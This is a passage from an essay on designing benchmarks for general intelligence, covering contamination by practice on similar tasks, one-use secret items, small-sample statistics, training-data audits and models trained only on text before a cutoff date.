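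Dhar and colleagues show that models that do better on ARC-AGI are not always the ones people prefer in conversation or that do best at practical tasks, which is a good reason not to rely on one benchmark. But they define generality as average performance over the range of tasks we care about. A model trained enough on every kind of task in that range would be general by this definition even if it couldn't learn new kinds. That may be enough for a company choosing a model for known work, but a test of general intelligence also has to test the ability to learn.

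### Keeping the tasks new

Chollet wrote that nobody should be able to practise for an ideal benchmark, and that test makers should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will. He thought his grid puzzles met this condition, but competitors later trained on large numbers of synthetic puzzles.

His mistake suggests that test makers should measure how much practice helps rather than rely only on their judgment. Before releasing a test, they could give the sample items to a separate team with an open model and a budget for data. The team would write or buy similar items, train the model on them and then test it on the hidden items. If the model's score rose from 20% to 60%, developers could presumably do the same. A small rise wouldn't prove that the test is safe from a developer with a thousand times the budget. Mercor has in effect run such a trial on its own benchmark, where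 practice on similar tasks raised an open model's success rate by 11 points.

If the hidden items require the same methods as the published samples, developers can use the samples as templates for training data. The samples should therefore teach people little beyond how to use the controls and submit an answer. ARC-AGI-3 takes a step in this direction, since its public and private games have few mechanics in common.

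Testing a closed model means sending the items to its developer's servers, so even well-hidden items eventually stop being new. The safest rule is to use each item once per developer. If a test had 55 items and a developer released four models a year, it would need 220 items a year. Several developers could receive the same items if they didn't share them. Limiting the number of runs also stops a developer from trying dozens of versions and publishing the luckiest score.

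At the rates ARC Prize paid its testers, having ten people try each of 220 tasks would cost less than $40,000 a year. Writing the tasks is more expensive. In an interview published by Epoch AI, the host said that new benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build and that models master most of them within months. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch, replied that the information benchmarks provide also becomes more valuable as AI improves. Greg Burnham suggested releasing a few hard items early to see whether models can already solve them before anyone spends six months on the rest.

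If a test uses new tasks each time, this year's scores are hard to compare with last year's, because one set of tasks may be harder. Open models can help, because testers can run them on their own computers without revealing the tasks. If the same five open models all do worse on the second set than on the first, the second set is probably harder.

### Who runs the test, and with what software

Shieber points out that someone who only reads a record of a test can't tell whether the questions were secret and random, because a dishonest judge and a prepared machine could produce the same record as an honest test. The only complete protection is to ask the questions yourself. Everyone else has to trust the tester, which is a good reason for the tester not to sell training data to the companies it ranks.

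Taking money from AI developers in other ways is a milder conflict. ARC Prize has accepted donations from five of them, and says that donations don't affect how it tests or scores models. It has also recruited academics in psychology and computer science, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, to audit its methods. Auditors can check that the test items stayed secret and that every model was tested under the same conditions, but their audit doesn't reveal what the models were trained on.

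Testers also need to settle on the harness before they see any results. Otherwise, a change in a model's memory can look like a change in its ability, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. For comparisons with people, the harness should let a model keep its earlier reasoning.

The human players should be new to the tasks, because practised players would make a model look slower to learn than it is. The human results should include people who gave up or failed, whom ARC-AGI-3's baseline leaves out.

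### Counting what the player has seen

To measure learning, testers have to record a model's score when it first sees the task and again after each example, move or failed attempt. A final score alone doesn't show whether the model learned the task during the test or already knew it.

A black-box test is much more informative when it uses secret random choices. Suppose a game has 64 possible rules, and a computer picks one at random just before play. The player can try things and get yes-or-no answers. Three answers can distinguish at most eight cases, so no player can name the right rule after three answers more than one time in eight on average. If a model does much better than that over many games, it must be getting information from somewhere else, such as a software flaw that reveals the rule.

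The random choice makes stored answers useless, but a model that has been trained on all 64 rules can still search among them, while a newcomer first has to imagine what the rules might be. So test makers need new sets of rules as well as new random choices.

Besides moves and examples, Chollet mentions computing time, energy and risk as things one might count when measuring how efficiently a system learns. A model that wins in ten moves after internally simulating a million games uses little experience but a lot of computation, so it would help to report both.

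### A small test in numbers

Suppose a test has 55 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the tasks are independent samples from a larger pool, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{55}} \approx 0.04$$

A model that averages 0.60 would probably score between 0.52 and 0.68 on the whole pool. That range is narrow enough to distinguish it from a model at 0.30, but a lead of two or three points over another model would mean little. Halving the error would take four times as many tasks.

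The calculation becomes less favourable if many of the tasks are alike. Imagine that the 55 tasks consist of 11 kinds with five of each, and that the scores within a kind have a correlation of 0.5. If we want to know how the model would do on *other* kinds of task, the variance is three times as large:

$$1 + (5-1)\times 0.5 = 3, \qquad 0.04 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.07$$

The likely range is now 0.46 to 0.74, and the 55 tasks provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. Using one task from each of 55 kinds would be much better, but inventing 55 unrelated kinds takes much more work than writing five versions of each of 11 kinds.

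Choosing the kinds of task is also hard. Chollet wanted tests to rely only on knowledge that people are probably born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to handle small numbers and simple shapes. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, but it excludes language and most of what people do at work. One compromise is to use ordinary language to describe invented situations where ordinary knowledge doesn't help. Learn2Play Bench, for example, has an office where stealing a lunch earns a promotion. Other tasks might involve an unfamiliar notation, a simulated machine with unlabelled controls, or negotiation with people whose customs the player has to discover.

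Each kind should also run from very easy to very hard. Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark shows how this can work in programming. The model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. The smallest programs are simple file tools, and the largest have about 100,000 lines. When Adamczewski described the test, the best models could reliably rebuild all but the hardest programs. He thought the same method could extend to programs with tens of millions of lines. But these are existing programs, so a model may have seen some of their code in training, and using larger ones would keep the test difficult without fixing this problem.

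None of these statistics corrects for preparation. If practice on similar tasks adds 0.1 to a model's score on every task, its average will be 0.1 too high whether there are 55 tasks or 5,500.

### Looking at the training data

Independent auditors with access to the training data could find the closest training examples to each test item and report how the model's score changes as those examples become less similar. Black-box testers can't do this. If a model scored 90% on items with close matches and 40% on equally difficult items without any, its overall score would mostly reflect training on similar items. Developers want to keep their training data secret, but the auditors wouldn't have to publish it.

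The similarity measure would be the weak point, as it is when developers filter their data. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' method compares solutions instead of texts, which is closer to what matters, but someone must first write every solution in the format it requires. Auditors would also need to see the RL environments and how often the developer used each one, since a list of documents leaves out much of a model's training.

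In a simpler audit, auditors would ask the developer which data vendors it paid, how many tasks it bought, and which benchmarks those tasks were modeled on. This wouldn't give a corrected score, but test makers would learn which kinds of task are no longer new.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Another approach is to control the training data from the start. If a model learns only from text written before a certain date, nobody can have prepared that text to resemble a later discovery.

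Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

A success would be very hard to explain as practice on similar problems, but we would learn little from a failure, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. The test also has only one item and measures one kind of ability, so a system could conceivably pass it and still be very bad at learning to run a shop.

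The cutoff would be hard to enforce. A scan of a book from 1905 may include a preface from 1980, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. If developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, their graders and examples come from the present. The wording of a question can also reveal later ideas. For example, asking whether gravity might be a matter of geometry gives away one of Einstein's main ideas.

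In Chollet's terms, general relativity would be new to the system but not to its developers. Even without meaning to cheat, they could include more papers on curved surfaces and Mercury's odd orbit, or keep adjusting the training until the model got closer to the theory. To prevent this, they would have to settle the data and training method first, then let someone else choose which discoveries to test. Using dozens of discoveries of varying difficulty would also keep the test from relying on a single item.

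This method can also test models that couldn't match Einstein. It has already been used to test talkie, a model trained on nothing published after 1930, on Python problems. Talkie's 260 billion training tokens are less than a hundredth of what a model trained on 30 trillion gets, which is one reason to expect weaker results from it on any test. But by Patel's estimate, they are still about 1,300 times as much as a person takes in. A cutoff date therefore removes modern examples that resemble the test problems, but it doesn't limit the model to a human amount of data.

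Test makers could also use date-limited models to check a black-box test before using it on closed models. They could give the test to talkie and the matching model its developers trained on web text, with instructions in plain English that avoid anything invented since talkie's cutoff. If the two models learned the new tasks equally fast, similar tasks in modern training data would probably not be giving much of an advantage. If the web-trained model learned much faster, the tasks would be less new than intended.
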